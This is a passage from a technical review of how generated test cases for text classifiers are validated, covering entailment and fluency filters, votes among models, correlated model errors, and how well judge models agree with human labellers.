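The total of 297 is also 86 short of the 383 pairs that the workers judged, which the study doesn't explain. The workers gave 818 usable answers, or about two per pair, so many pairs may have had a tied vote. Ties could also explain a mismatch in the results for words that the language model weakened. The study reports that 89.8% of these new texts kept their label and 95.5% were fluent. If both figures covered the same texts, at least 85% would have had both properties, but the study reports 74.1%. The researchers may have left tied pairs out of the separate figures and counted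 them as failures in the combined one. If so, the 94.7% describes only the cases on which the workers agreed.

The perplexity check helped much less, raising the share of fluent texts only from 70% to 76%. It accepted 275 of 317 texts, and workers considered 209 of those fluent. It rejected just 6% of the fluent texts but accepted 69% of the texts that workers did not consider fluent.

### Which edits pass the filter

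The workers' judgments also differ by the kind of edit. The last column below gives the share of texts that passed both the entailment and perplexity checks.

| Edit | Label preserved | Fluent | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model weakens the key word | 89.8% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Language model inserts a misleading word | 78.1% | 77.0% | 37.3% |
| Rule puts a misleading word at the start | 81.1% | 42.1% | 47.8% |
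| Rule puts a misleading word in a random place | 81.0% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| Rule deletes the key word | 73.7% | 43.5% | 37.5% |

The language model's safest edits were those that weakened a word, and most of them passed. Its insertions were much more fluent than those made by rule, but they kept the label no more often. For example, the model could insert "albeit terrible" into a compliment.

The quality of the generator affects the final result as much as the filter does. If the entailment check has the same error rates for every kind of edit, about 3% of the accepted cases would be invalid when the language model weakens words, and about 9% when a rule deletes them. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, false alarms would make up 36% of the reported failures with weakened words and 64% with deleted words. The real error rates probably differ by edit, but the study doesn't report them separately.

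The table also shows that the two checks together rejected many correctly labelled texts. When a rule deleted the key word, 73.7% of the texts kept their label but only 37.5% passed the filter, so at least 36 of every 100 were rejected despite having the right label. Many of these were probably ungrammatical, and a tester may be glad to discard them. But a classifier that gets them wrong has still made a real mistake, because their labels were right.

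These figures all come from tasks in which the classifier reads a single text. The study did not test entailment pairs, where a small change in meaning is more likely to affect the label, so its error rates for this filter shouldn't be applied to them.

### How much of the fall in failures is real

After filtering, the classifiers seemed far more robust. In the most striking case, deleting the key word from film reviews changed DistilBERT's answer in 17.57% of the new texts, but only 1.71% both changed the answer and passed the filter. The study concludes that unfiltered tests greatly exaggerate how fragile these classifiers are.

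The next table gives DistilBERT's results for three kinds of edit. Both percentages appear to be shares of all the generated texts, because the researchers compare the numbers of verified failures by taking ratios of such percentages.

| Dataset | Edit | Failures before filtering | Failures after filtering | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Rule deletes the key word | 17.57% | 1.71% | 10% |
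| Film reviews | Language model weakens it | 7.10% | 2.54% | 36% |
| Film reviews | Language model inserts a word | 8.70% | 0.48% | 6% |
| News | Rule deletes the key word | 2.37% | 0.84% | 35% |
| News | Language model weakens it | 1.56% | 0.86% | 55% |
| News | Language model inserts a word | 1.53% | 0.33% | 22% |
| GitHub issues | Rule deletes the key word | 4.03% | 2.42% | 60% |
| GitHub issues | Language model weakens it | 11.08% | 8.48% | 77% |
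| GitHub issues | Language model inserts a word | 16.01% | 8.32% | 52% |

On film reviews, deletion found more than twice as many failures as weakening before filtering, but fewer afterward. A tester who compared raw failure counts would have chosen deletion, which does more damage to the text.

Some of the fall on film reviews must be real, because the word that most affects a sentiment classifier is often the word that carries the opinion. Deleting "boring" from "a boring film" leaves nothing negative, so DistilBERT would be right to change its answer. When a word is deleted from a long GitHub issue, the rest of the text usually still describes the same bug, and 60% of the failures from deletion on GitHub issues remained after filtering.

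But the filter also rejects short texts more often, whether or not the label has changed. Deleting any informative word from a short sentence leaves text that no longer entails the original, and one awkward gap sharply raises the average perplexity. Both effects would remove valid failures from the reviews.

Out of 1,000 deletions on film reviews, about 176 changed DistilBERT's answer. Of those, 17 passed the filter and 159 did not. If all 159 had a wrong label, the filter discarded no valid cases that exposed an error, but this assumption is too favourable to the filter. If the 176 were typical of deletions in general, about 74% of them, or 130, kept their label, and the filter discarded at least 113 valid cases. This assumption is too harsh, because a good classifier is more likely to change its answer when a text's label has changed.

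The error rates from the human comparison can't narrow this range. The entailment check accepted 19% of invalid cases in that sample, so even if all 176 failures had been invalid, about 34 should have passed, but only 17 did. Either the perplexity check removed many of the others, or the entailment check rejects deletions from film reviews more often than it rejects the mixture of edits and datasets that the workers read. Someone would have to read a sample of the 159 failures that the filter removed to find out how many were real.

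When Morris and colleagues tightened the thresholds for attacks on film reviews, the success rate dropped from 86.6% to 10.6%, while readers' average agreement that the attacks preserved the meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5. These ratings don't show how many valid attacks the stricter thresholds ruled out.

Studies that check only the accepted cases also can't show how much a filter contributed or how many good paraphrases it rejected. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an entailment check and several judge models selected paraphrases of mathematical and factual questions. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the selection in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers take this to confirm that the retained paraphrases keep their meaning. However, the filter's effect remains unknown without the share of good paraphrases before selection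 or any check of the rejected ones.

### Filtering edits that should change the label

When an edit is meant to flip the label, testers can instead reject new texts that are too close to the original. Huang and colleagues suggest using AEON this way but did not test it. *ALEE* (2026), which builds test sentences for embedding models, rejects an edit if the entailment model finds entailment in both directions, or if the probability of entailment exceeds 0.8 in either direction. This catches edits that the generator failed to carry out.

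*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule, keeping an edited sentence only if an entailment model classified it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people then read 200 of the accepted pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them. A rule this strict probably also rejected many good edits, but the readers' check could not measure this because they saw only accepted pairs.

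A change in meaning does not always change the label. Two review sentences can contradict each other without either expressing an opinion. In an entailment pair, whether the label changes can depend on the premise. Suppose a generator changes the neutral hypothesis "The dog is asleep" to "The dog is running". If the premise is "The dog is at home", the new hypothesis is also neutral. If the premise is "The dog is lying on the sofa", the new hypothesis is a contradiction. A comparison with the original can show that an edit changed the meaning, but the tester has to read the new text to check its label.

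## Labels checked by agreement among several models

A validator can also ignore the original text, give the new text to several classifiers, and accept the case if enough of them return the intended label. This works for sentences a language model wrote from scratch, and it tests the label instead of the meaning.

The method reverses differential testing because the tester trusts the classifiers and doubts the label. Suppose a case is labeled "negative" and a classifier predicts "positive". The tester records a failure if that classifier is the model under test, but counts the same prediction as evidence that the label is wrong if the classifier is one of the voters.

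As with any validator, this becomes circular when the voters share the mistakes of the model under test.

### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose there are two labels and three voters. Each voter gives the true label 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if two voters are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three voters are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With nine such voters, it would be wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000. Condorcet published the general result in 1785, showing that if voters are independent and better than chance, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right.

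Now suppose the three voters all mislabel the same 5% of cases, such as a kind of sarcasm they take literally. The majority is wrong on all of those cases, so its error rate cannot fall below 5%, even with more voters that mislabel the same cases. If each voter is still 90% accurate overall, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that if every model is wrong on a share β of the items, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the items.

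A blind spot shared by the voters does more harm when the model under test has it too. In the next table, a generator has produced 900 valid and 100 invalid cases, and the validator accepts a case if at least two of the three voters return the intended label. Like each voter, the model under test is 90% accurate and has the blind spot, but its other mistakes are independent of the voters' mistakes.

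| | All cases | Accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Valid cases | 900 | 848 |
| Invalid cases | 100 | 6 |
| Real failures reported | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | 90 | 1 |

Acceptance precision is over 99%, and a developer who reads the 46 reports will find almost nothing wrong with them. But half of the real failures are missing from the reports, so the model appears to be 95% accurate when it is 90% accurate.

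### How often models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the mistakes that language models share when labelling entailment. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its label differed from the people's most common one.

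If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on less than one pair. They were wrong together on 51, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two always fail together. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes, with k as the number of voters and φ as the average correlation:

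k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. The best single model was right on 71.8%. On pairs from SNLI, the best single model was clearly more accurate than the majority, at 84.2% compared with 77.7%.

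Kohli's pairs were unusually ambiguous. At least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of them, so a sizeable minority of readers also gave many of the answers counted as the models' mistakes. Even on those 179 clearer pairs, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

Choosing voters from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

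A lower correlation may also do little to reduce the number of shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims will both accept 1% of them if their errors are independent, 3.3% if the correlation between their errors is 0.26, and 4.5% if it is 0.39. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, using small classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models accepted the same false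 claim almost as often (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family.

More accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The rate was higher for more accurate models. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. A panel of weak models would similarly underrate a strong classifier, because the classifier's correct labels would count as errors wherever the panel was wrong.

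Using one model several times, with different prompts or examples, improves accuracy only slightly. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three versions of a classifier, all based on the same model, with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. Their majority vote was 87.7% accurate. If their errors had been independent, it would have been about 94% accurate.

There is less direct evidence for sentiment. Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, found that a vote among three older models did no better than the best of them on financial headlines. But they took their labels from the next day's market movements, and every model scored only about 0.5, so the result is weak evidence about sentences whose sentiment a reader can judge.

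An average correlation can also hide a blind spot that all the models share. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the invented blind spot of 5% is not an extreme assumption.

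Testers can find some shared mistakes without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite. If two models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. It caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. For entailment, a tester could give the voting models a hypothesis and then its full negation. If two models answer "entailment" both times, they share at least one wrong answer.

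### Why unanimity removes hard cases

Most of the models may agree on a wrong label, so a tester might accept a case only if every model returns the intended label. This makes the accepted labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, because models disagree most on difficult sentences.

Suppose 800 of the 900 valid cases are easy and the other 100 are hard. Each of three voters gets 95% of the easy cases and half of the hard ones right, so each is 90% accurate overall. The model under test has the same accuracy on each group, and the models' errors are independent within each group.

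| | All valid cases | Accepted by a majority | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 800 | 794 | 686 |
| Hard cases | 100 | 50 | 13 |
| Real failures of the model | 90 | 65 | 41 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 7.7% | 5.8% |

Requiring all the models to agree on a label removes only 14% of the easy cases but 87% of the hard ones. It removes more than half of the real failures, even though every rejected case in the table has the right label.

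Kohli's results with nine voters show how many valid cases a vote can reject. If a tester had used the people's most common answers as the intended labels, all 1,000 cases would have been valid. Requiring a unanimous vote would have rejected 71% of them, leaving only 290, and requiring a majority would have rejected 28%. Even when the vote was unanimous, the answer differed from the people's choice 9.1% of the time.

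### How AutoTestForge uses its votes

Xing and colleagues' AutoTestForge uses language models to write templates and word pools, and checks labels by a vote among several models. CheckList fills each template to make 500 sentences. AutoTestForge then takes a fifth of these, masks five randomly chosen words in each and has RoBERTa suggest replacements. A masked word may be the one that carries the opinion, so the labels of the new sentences need checking.

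For sentiment, the voters are five older classifiers: two versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of XLNet. Their training data came from four collections of reviews, and each was between 90% and 97% accurate on its own collection. For a sentence x with intended label l(x), the consistency score is the share of the N voters that return that label:

score(x) = (number of voters with Mᵢ(x) = l(x)) / N

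A footnote in the paper defines a mismatch as a vote of 1, but the paper's explanation of the rule only makes sense if a match counts as 1. AutoTestForge applies the score twice, once after the word filling and once at the end.

| Voters returning the intended label | First filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Drops the case | Drops the case |
| Three or four | Keeps it | Keeps it |
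| Two or fewer | Has GPT-3.5 rewrite it, then keeps the result | Keeps it |

Xing and colleagues drop the unanimous cases because they consider these cases too easy to be useful. They describe the rewriting as "optimizing" the case but don't specify whether GPT-3.5 changes the sentence, the label or both.

AutoTestForge expands the set between the two filters. It swaps words for related ones, adds mentions of social groups and spelling errors, and runs three attack methods. One swap in the paper turns "delicious" into "acceptable", and Xing and colleagues use a RoBERTa score to limit such changes.

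The final filter removes only the cases whose labels have the most support. A case stays in the test if none of the five voters returns the intended label, even though this is often a sign that the label is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and it didn't match the answer key. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

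Adding 100 invalid cases to the invented ones in the unanimity example shows the effect of this filter. The added cases are as easy to label as the easy valid ones. With five voters, the filter keeps about 278 of the 900 valid cases and nearly all of the invalid ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 26%. The reported failure rate of a similar classifier rises from 18.5% to about 40%, even though the filter has found no new failures.

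### What a high detection rate can't show

Xing and colleagues measure success by the error-detection rate, which is the share of cases that the model under test fails. Four small sentiment classifiers failed on average 30.89% of AutoTestForge's cases, compared with 15.97% of CheckList's cases and 8.88% of the items in ordinary datasets. On a second task, judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, the average error-detection rate for AutoTestForge was 34.58%.

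The final filter accounts for part of the difference. It keeps a case only if at least one of the five voters disagrees with its label, so the voters must fail at least 20% of the kept cases on average, however accurate they are. Ordinary datasets still contain the easy cases that this filter removes.

The paper reports no human check of the final labels, but Xing and colleagues used a classifier to grade the quality of the writing. When language models produced both the sentence descriptions and the templates, the classifier gave a "low" rating to under 1% of the original cases and 32% of the expanded ones. Like the fluency checks in other filters, these grades are only weak evidence about the labels.

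A failure rate of 30.89% could therefore come from very different classifiers. If every label were right, the classifiers would be wrong on 31% of the cases. If 29% of the labels were wrong, classifiers that are 95% accurate would produce the same rate, and about 88% of the reported failures would be false alarms.

GPT-4o is a stronger model than the much smaller RoBERTa classifier, but it failed slightly more of AutoTestForge's sentiment cases (28.4% compared with 25.8%), which is a reason to suspect the labels. GPT-4o failed only 6.9% of the sentences made by filling templates, without the later expansion. Its prompt named the labels inconsistently, but the prompt was the same for both sets of sentences. The attacks may have produced some difficult valid sentences, but they may also have changed the sentiment of others. In most cases, the attacked sentences had detection rates above 50%.

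Two of the five voters, BERT and RoBERTa trained on SST-2, were also among the four models being tested. The final filter drops only cases with a unanimous vote, so it never drops a case that either of them fails. It can drop cases that the other two models, DistilBERT and ALBERT, fail. BERT did better than DistilBERT and ALBERT on the ordinary datasets, on CheckList's cases and on the cases from another tool, TestAug. It did worse than both on AutoTestForge's cases, failing 34.8%, compared with 33.1% for DistilBERT and 29.8% for ALBERT. The filter could have caused this reversal, but the expanded sentences may also have been harder for BERT for some other reason.

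### When the vote supplies the label

In *Effective Black Box Testing of Sentiment Analysis Classification Networks*, Karbasizadeh, Faghih and Golshanrad (2024) use a vote to create labels, rather than to check existing ones as AutoTestForge does. They tested classifiers that assign one of six emotions to a text. They looked for combinations missing from a set of tweets, such as a sad verb with a joyful adverb, then had Claude 3 Opus write sentences containing them.

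These sentences had no labels, so six existing emotion classifiers voted on each one. Each vote counted in proportion to the classifier's accuracy, and the emotion with the highest total became the label. The accuracies were all between 92.6% and 93.1%, so the weights could do little more than break ties.

The researchers measured the accuracy of all six classifiers on one dataset, but they generated the new sentences specifically to be unlike the existing data. The 93% figure is therefore least informative about the sentences the classifiers had to label. Accuracy fell by 6.5% on average when they added the new sentences to the test. This shows that the model under test disagreed with the six classifiers more often, but either the model or the classifiers could have been wrong.

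The sentences had no intended label, so the voters could not reject any for being mislabeled. A tester could at least set aside sentences that split the voters evenly, but the tie-breaking weights label those too.

### People reading the disagreements

In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) use disagreement between models only to find sentences worth reading. They had Llama 2 7B write 100,000 sentences, each starting from a few words of a film review. Llama 2 then classified the sentences, and its labels served as the reference for two smaller classifiers, DistilBERT and a large version of RoBERTa. Llama 2 was hardly more accurate than the models under test, scoring 93.0% on a standard set of film reviews, compared with 92.4% for RoBERTa and 91.0% for DistilBERT.

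For each classifier, the researchers sorted the sentences by how far its probabilities differed from Llama 2's. People then studied the 10,000 largest disagreements, looking for words and constructions that the classifier seemed to handle incorrectly. They wrote templates for 12 such patterns and set the labels themselves. One template, labeled positive, is "I thought this ___ was ___. But I was wrong.", with a noun in the first gap and a negative adjective in the second. RoBERTa classified 10% of the resulting sentences correctly, and DistilBERT 3%.

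This avoids the most harmful effect of a bad reference, which is that its mistakes become labels. If Llama 2 misreads a sentence, a person only wastes a little time on it. But the method misses patterns that Llama 2 and the classifier misread in the same way, because the two models don't disagree on those sentences.

Templates also depend on the judgment of the people who write them. Zhao and colleagues had only two labels, so they had to treat "I don't think this book is awful" as positive, though many readers would call it neutral. RoBERTa matched the label on 71% of such sentences and DistilBERT on 47%, and some of the answers that didn't match may be as reasonable as the label. A doubtful label affects every sentence made from the template, but a reviewer can check it by reading a single line.

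### Asking again without showing the label

The simplest agreement check compares the intended label with one other answer. In *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026), the language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote short texts to match given labels. In a second call, the same model received the texts without the labels and chose a label for each. The researchers discarded every text for which the second answer differed from the intended label. They used the remaining texts to train and test Laya, the small classifier whose doubtful test labels came up earlier.

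The share of texts kept depended heavily on the task. For customer sentiment, 106 of 111 texts remained (95%). For urgency, with the options "not urgent", "soon" and "blocking", only 229 of 477 did (48%). The sentiment texts were probably easy, because the instructions were to write texts that a careful person would find unambiguous. One reads "Wow. Just wow. Incredible service."

Khan and Logesh L warn that this filter removes hard but valid cases along with ambiguous ones, and that it can't remove mistakes Qwen makes consistently. Those mistakes remain because both calls use the same model. If Qwen always takes a certain kind of sarcastic complaint for praise, it may write one when asked for a positive text and then label it positive.

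A model's agreement with itself across many calls can be poor evidence that its answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1, an older model, with each set answering one graduate-level science question. When at least 80% of the answers in a set agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Sentiment is much easier, so the error rate should be far lower, but repeated calls would not remove a consistent mistake.

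Khan and Logesh L had gemma4-31b, a model from outside the Qwen family, label the test texts without seeing the intended labels. It agreed with the intended label on 105 of the 106 sentiment texts and on 94% to 97% of the texts in the other sets they report. This makes it unlikely that many of the sentiment labels are errors specific to Qwen, although the two families may make some of the same errors.

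But gemma4-31b was given none of the texts Qwen's filter discarded. Khan and Logesh L also give no separate agreement figure for urgency, the task on which Qwen's labels were least consistent. They used no human readers. People could read the 248 discarded urgency texts to separate the hard but valid cases from those with no clear answer.

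## How well judge models agree with people about changed labels

When an edit is supposed to change a label, a tester needs a fresh label for the new text, from people or from a judge model, to confirm that it did. Researchers usually sum up the result as a label flip rate, the share of rewrites whose new label differs from the original's:

LFR = (1/N) Σ 1(y′ₖ ≠ yₖ)

N is the number of rewrites, yₖ is the dataset's label for original k, and y′ₖ is the label the judge gives the rewrite of k. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

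A judge's own mistakes can count as flips. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored only about 51% on ordinary SNLI pairs in tests by Wang and colleagues, so roughly half of those pairs would count as flips even without any edit. The flip rate also doesn't depend on which new label the judge chose. If a generator is meant to turn a neutral pair into a contradiction and the judge labels the result entailment, the rewrite still counts as a flip, although its intended label is wrong.

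Flip rates from different papers may not measure the same thing. *iFlip* reports flip rates for BERT and RoBERTa, but it also uses feedback such as the classifier's confidence to guide the rewriting. A high flip rate in that paper may show only that the rewrites changed a classifier's answer.

### Fifteen judges and ninety readers

In *Truth or Twist?*, first published in May 2025, Wang and colleagues compared judge models with people. Five older models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3) rewrote film reviews from SST-2, entailment pairs from SNLI and news articles from AG News, which are labelled by topic with four options. Each model used two methods. FIZLE rewrites a text around its key words, while FLARE first identifies the features behind the label and then changes as few words as possible.

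Fifteen judge models then labelled the rewrites without seeing the intended labels. Each generator had seven judges, related to it in different ways:

- **Same model:** the generator labelled its own rewrites.
- **Same family:** another size of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 did so.
- **Distilled:** the judge had the generator's size and architecture, but DeepSeek had trained it further on the output of a stronger model.
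- **Independent, with fine-tuning:** BERT and RoBERTa came from other families and had extra training on the dataset in question.
- **Independent, without fine-tuning:** Phi4-14B and Mistral-Large also came from other families, but had no such training.

Wang and colleagues had 90 native English speakers label the rewrites of 45 originals from each dataset. For each combination of generator, method and dataset, they noted which judge's flip rate was closest to the people's rate and which was furthest from it. For each type of judge, they then divided the number of times it was closest by the number of times it was furthest. Independent judges without fine-tuning scored 2.17, distilled judges 0.83 and fine-tuned judges 0.54. They conclude that a tester should choose an independent judge that has not been fine-tuned on the dataset.

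### Turning the differences back into rates

The main results are differences in flip rate, which must be the people's rate minus the judge's, although the researchers say they subtracted the other way. People counted every SNLI rewrite as flipped, and the SNLI differences are all positive, so the subtraction the researchers describe would give judges impossible flip rates, as high as 162%. An example in the appendix confirms the correct order. Llama 3 8B reported flips in 70.20% of its own film-review rewrites and people in 46.67%, and the published difference is −23.53.

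A negative difference therefore means that the judge reported more flips than people did. On SST-2, this was true of every judge in nine of the ten combinations of generator and method. On SNLI, every judge reported fewer flips than people did.

The next table converts the differences for one generator, Qwen2.5-14B, using FIZLE. The judges' percentages appear to cover 500 rewrites per dataset, but people read only 45, so the published differences compare judges and people on different sets of texts. The appendix also gives the judges' rates on the same 45 rewrites, which the table shows as counts.

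| Judge | SST-2 flips, all rewrites | SST-2 flips, of 45 | SNLI flips, all rewrites | SNLI flips, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (same model) | 86.4% | 42 | 82.2% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (same family) | 85.8% | 44 | 78.8% | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (distilled) | 86.8% | 43 | 81.6% | 41 |
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 80.8% | 39 | 68.2% | 33 |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 81.8% | 39 | 61.4% | 26 |
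| Phi4-14B (independent) | 85.4% | 42 | 86.2% | 39 |
| Mistral-Large (independent) | 86.2% | 42 | 78.0% | 37 |
| People | – | 26 | – | 45 |

If the people were right, these judges would be very poor validators for film reviews. Qwen2.5-14B labeled 42 rewrites as flipped, while people labeled 26. Even if the 42 include all 26, the other 16 must be among the 19 rewrites that people considered unchanged. The model's false acceptance rate is therefore at least 84%, and its acceptance precision is at most 62%, compared with 58% for accepting every rewrite.

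On SNLI, the same judge accepted 38 rewrites, and people agreed that all 38 labels had flipped, giving it a precision of 100%. Its false rejection rate was 16%. But people judged every SNLI rewrite to be flipped, so a program that always answered "flipped" would have matched them perfectly. The SNLI results therefore can't show whether a judge recognises a failed edit.

Random mistakes don't explain why the judge found more flips than people did in film reviews. Qwen2.5-14B was about 93% accurate on ordinary SST-2 sentences. If 58% of the rewrites had really flipped and the judge mislabelled a random 7% of all the rewrites, it would mark about 57% as flipped, but it marked 86%. Either the rewrites bias judge models towards marking a flip, or people mislabelled many of the rewrites.

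### Reasons to doubt the human labels

With 45 texts, a rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so sampling error alone would not explain the gap in this example. People's flip rates for SST-2 were also low across all ten combinations, averaging 58%. For Llama 3 70B with FIZLE, people's flip rate was 42%, while the seven judge models' rates ranged from 74% to 86%. SST-2 has two labels, so readers who answered at random would have found flips in about half of the rewrites. A model that labels film reviews with 94% accuracy would probably be able to reverse the sentiment of most of them.

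The SNLI result is odd in the opposite way, because people found no failures in 450 rewrites of the same 45 pairs. Even a 1% failure rate would have produced four or five. One of the models that wrote the rewrites, Llama 3 8B, correctly labeled only about half of ordinary SNLI pairs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that words inserted by the generator swayed the readers, while the judge models considered the whole text. If so, the judges that agreed least with people on SNLI may have been the most accurate on that dataset. The instructions may also have confused the readers. They described the texts as explanations and the study as research into how participants "simulate model behavior", but the researchers needed the label that best fitted each text.

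The number of readers doesn't match the design either. Ninety people read 15 texts each, which makes 1,350 judgments. The design also has 1,350 texts, 45 for each combination of two methods, five generators and three datasets. That allows one reading per text, but the paper reports at least two. Agreement among the readers was only moderate, and where no label had a majority, the researchers chose one themselves.

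### How much independence helps

Counting closest and worst matches ignores how large the gaps were. Averaging the absolute values of the published differences makes independent judges look worse than the counts do. Each figure below is the average distance from the people's flip rate, in percentage points, across five generators and two methods.

| Judge | SST-2 | SNLI | AG News | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
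| Same model | 26 | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| Same family | 24 | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Distilled | 26 | 34 | 27 | 29 |
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 22 | 32 | 42 | 32 |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 23 | 35 | 43 | 34 |
| Phi4-14B (independent) | 25 | 28 | 26 | 26 |
| Mistral-Large (independent) | 20 | 41 | 32 | 31 |

Phi4-14B has the smallest average gap, but Mistral-Large does worse than the generator judging its own rewrites. These two independent judges, neither of them fine-tuned, have an average gap of 29 points, about the same as the same-model and same-family judges. Fine-tuned judges do worst overall, but only because of the news articles. On sentiment and entailment, their average gap is about the same as the other groups'.

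Mistral-Large also shows why the closest match can be misleading. It reported fewer flips than most judges. This brought it closest to people in six of the ten combinations on SST-2, where nearly all the judges reported too many flips. On SNLI, every judge reported too few, so the same tendency put Mistral-Large furthest from people for all five generators that used FLARE.

A judge model and people can also report the same overall rate while disagreeing about individual texts. People counted 33 of the 45 film reviews that Llama 3 8B rewrote with FLARE as flipped, and so did Llama 3 70B. If both considered the same 12 reviews unchanged, they agreed completely, but if their two groups of 12 had no review in common, they disagreed on 24 of the 45. The paper doesn't give the case-by-case labels for SST-2 that would show which texts they agreed on.

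Wang and colleagues published the conference version in October 2025. Its abstract mentions four generators instead of five, and its revised tables leave out Qwen2.5-7B and add Gemini 1.5 Pro and a vote among the judges. The description of the subtraction is still wrong. For the three smaller remaining generators, Gemini's rates differ from people's by an average of 23 points, slightly better than Phi4's 25. But Gemini's SNLI differences are identical for FIZLE and FLARE, which suggests a copying error. Most of the vote's figures for these generators are also identical to RoBERTa's.

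### Why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide

BERT scored 95% on ordinary news articles and Phi4-14B only 80%, but Phi4 agreed more closely with people about how often edits changed the label. When Qwen2.5-14B rewrote articles with FIZLE, people judged that the label had changed in 84% of them, compared with 70% for Phi4 and 38% for BERT. A score on a dataset's own texts measures how well a model recognises their usual features. An edited text can combine features of two categories, and a classifier may have learned to rely on the ones that the edit left in place.

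One rewrite was meant to turn a baseball report into business news. The generator added "in Stock Market" to the headline and changed "14 batters" to "14 deals", but the text still named the pitcher Randy Johnson and his team, the Arizona Diamondbacks. The judge's written reasoning first included the fact that Johnson is a baseball player, but its final label was "business" because of the stock-market words. Readers could reasonably disagree with that label, because the edited text fits neither topic properly.

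Wang and colleagues put the average gap between people and the best judge at 22.78 points, and the revised text keeps that number, but they don't explain how they calculated it. Picking the closest judge in each of the 30 combinations gives an average of about 21.7, so their figure probably also depends on choosing the judge after seeing the people's answers. A tester has to choose beforehand, and using Phi4-14B throughout would have given an average gap of 26 points.

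The researchers conclude that people still need to check rewrites. That is sensible, but the 22.78-point gap in overall rates includes mistakes by the readers and differences between the samples, as well as mistakes by the judges. The error rate on individual texts could be higher or lower than this gap.

### What retraining adds

Wang and colleagues also tested whether closer agreement with people makes a judge's labels more useful for training. They trained BERT on 500 original examples from each dataset, then added rewrites labelled by different judges. These raised accuracy on all three original test sets. For film reviews and news, labels from the fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa judges helped most, whichever of the four generators wrote the rewrites, even though these judges agreed least with people about news. The researchers suggest that these labels helped because the judges and the trained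 classifier had similar architectures.

They then tested the classifiers on the rewrites that people had labelled. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining, with the range across generators and judges.

| Dataset | Without rewrites | With rewrites | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 51.6% | 52.3–60.0% | 50% |
| SNLI | 28.9% | 22.2–39.6% | 33% |
| AG News | 30.7% | 23.5–30.1% | 25% |

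On AG News, every set of added rewrites made the classifier worse when scored against human labels. On SNLI, average accuracy was 37% with labels from Phi4-14B and 28% with labels from Mistral-Large, although both are independent judges without fine-tuning. The correlation between a judge's rank for agreement with people and its rank for retraining was 0.41 on AG News and weaker on the other datasets. These results give little support for choosing judges by independence. The near-chance scores on SST-2 are another reason to suspect the human labels, since the same classifiers scored between 78% and 87% on ordinary reviews.

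### Showing the judge the intended label

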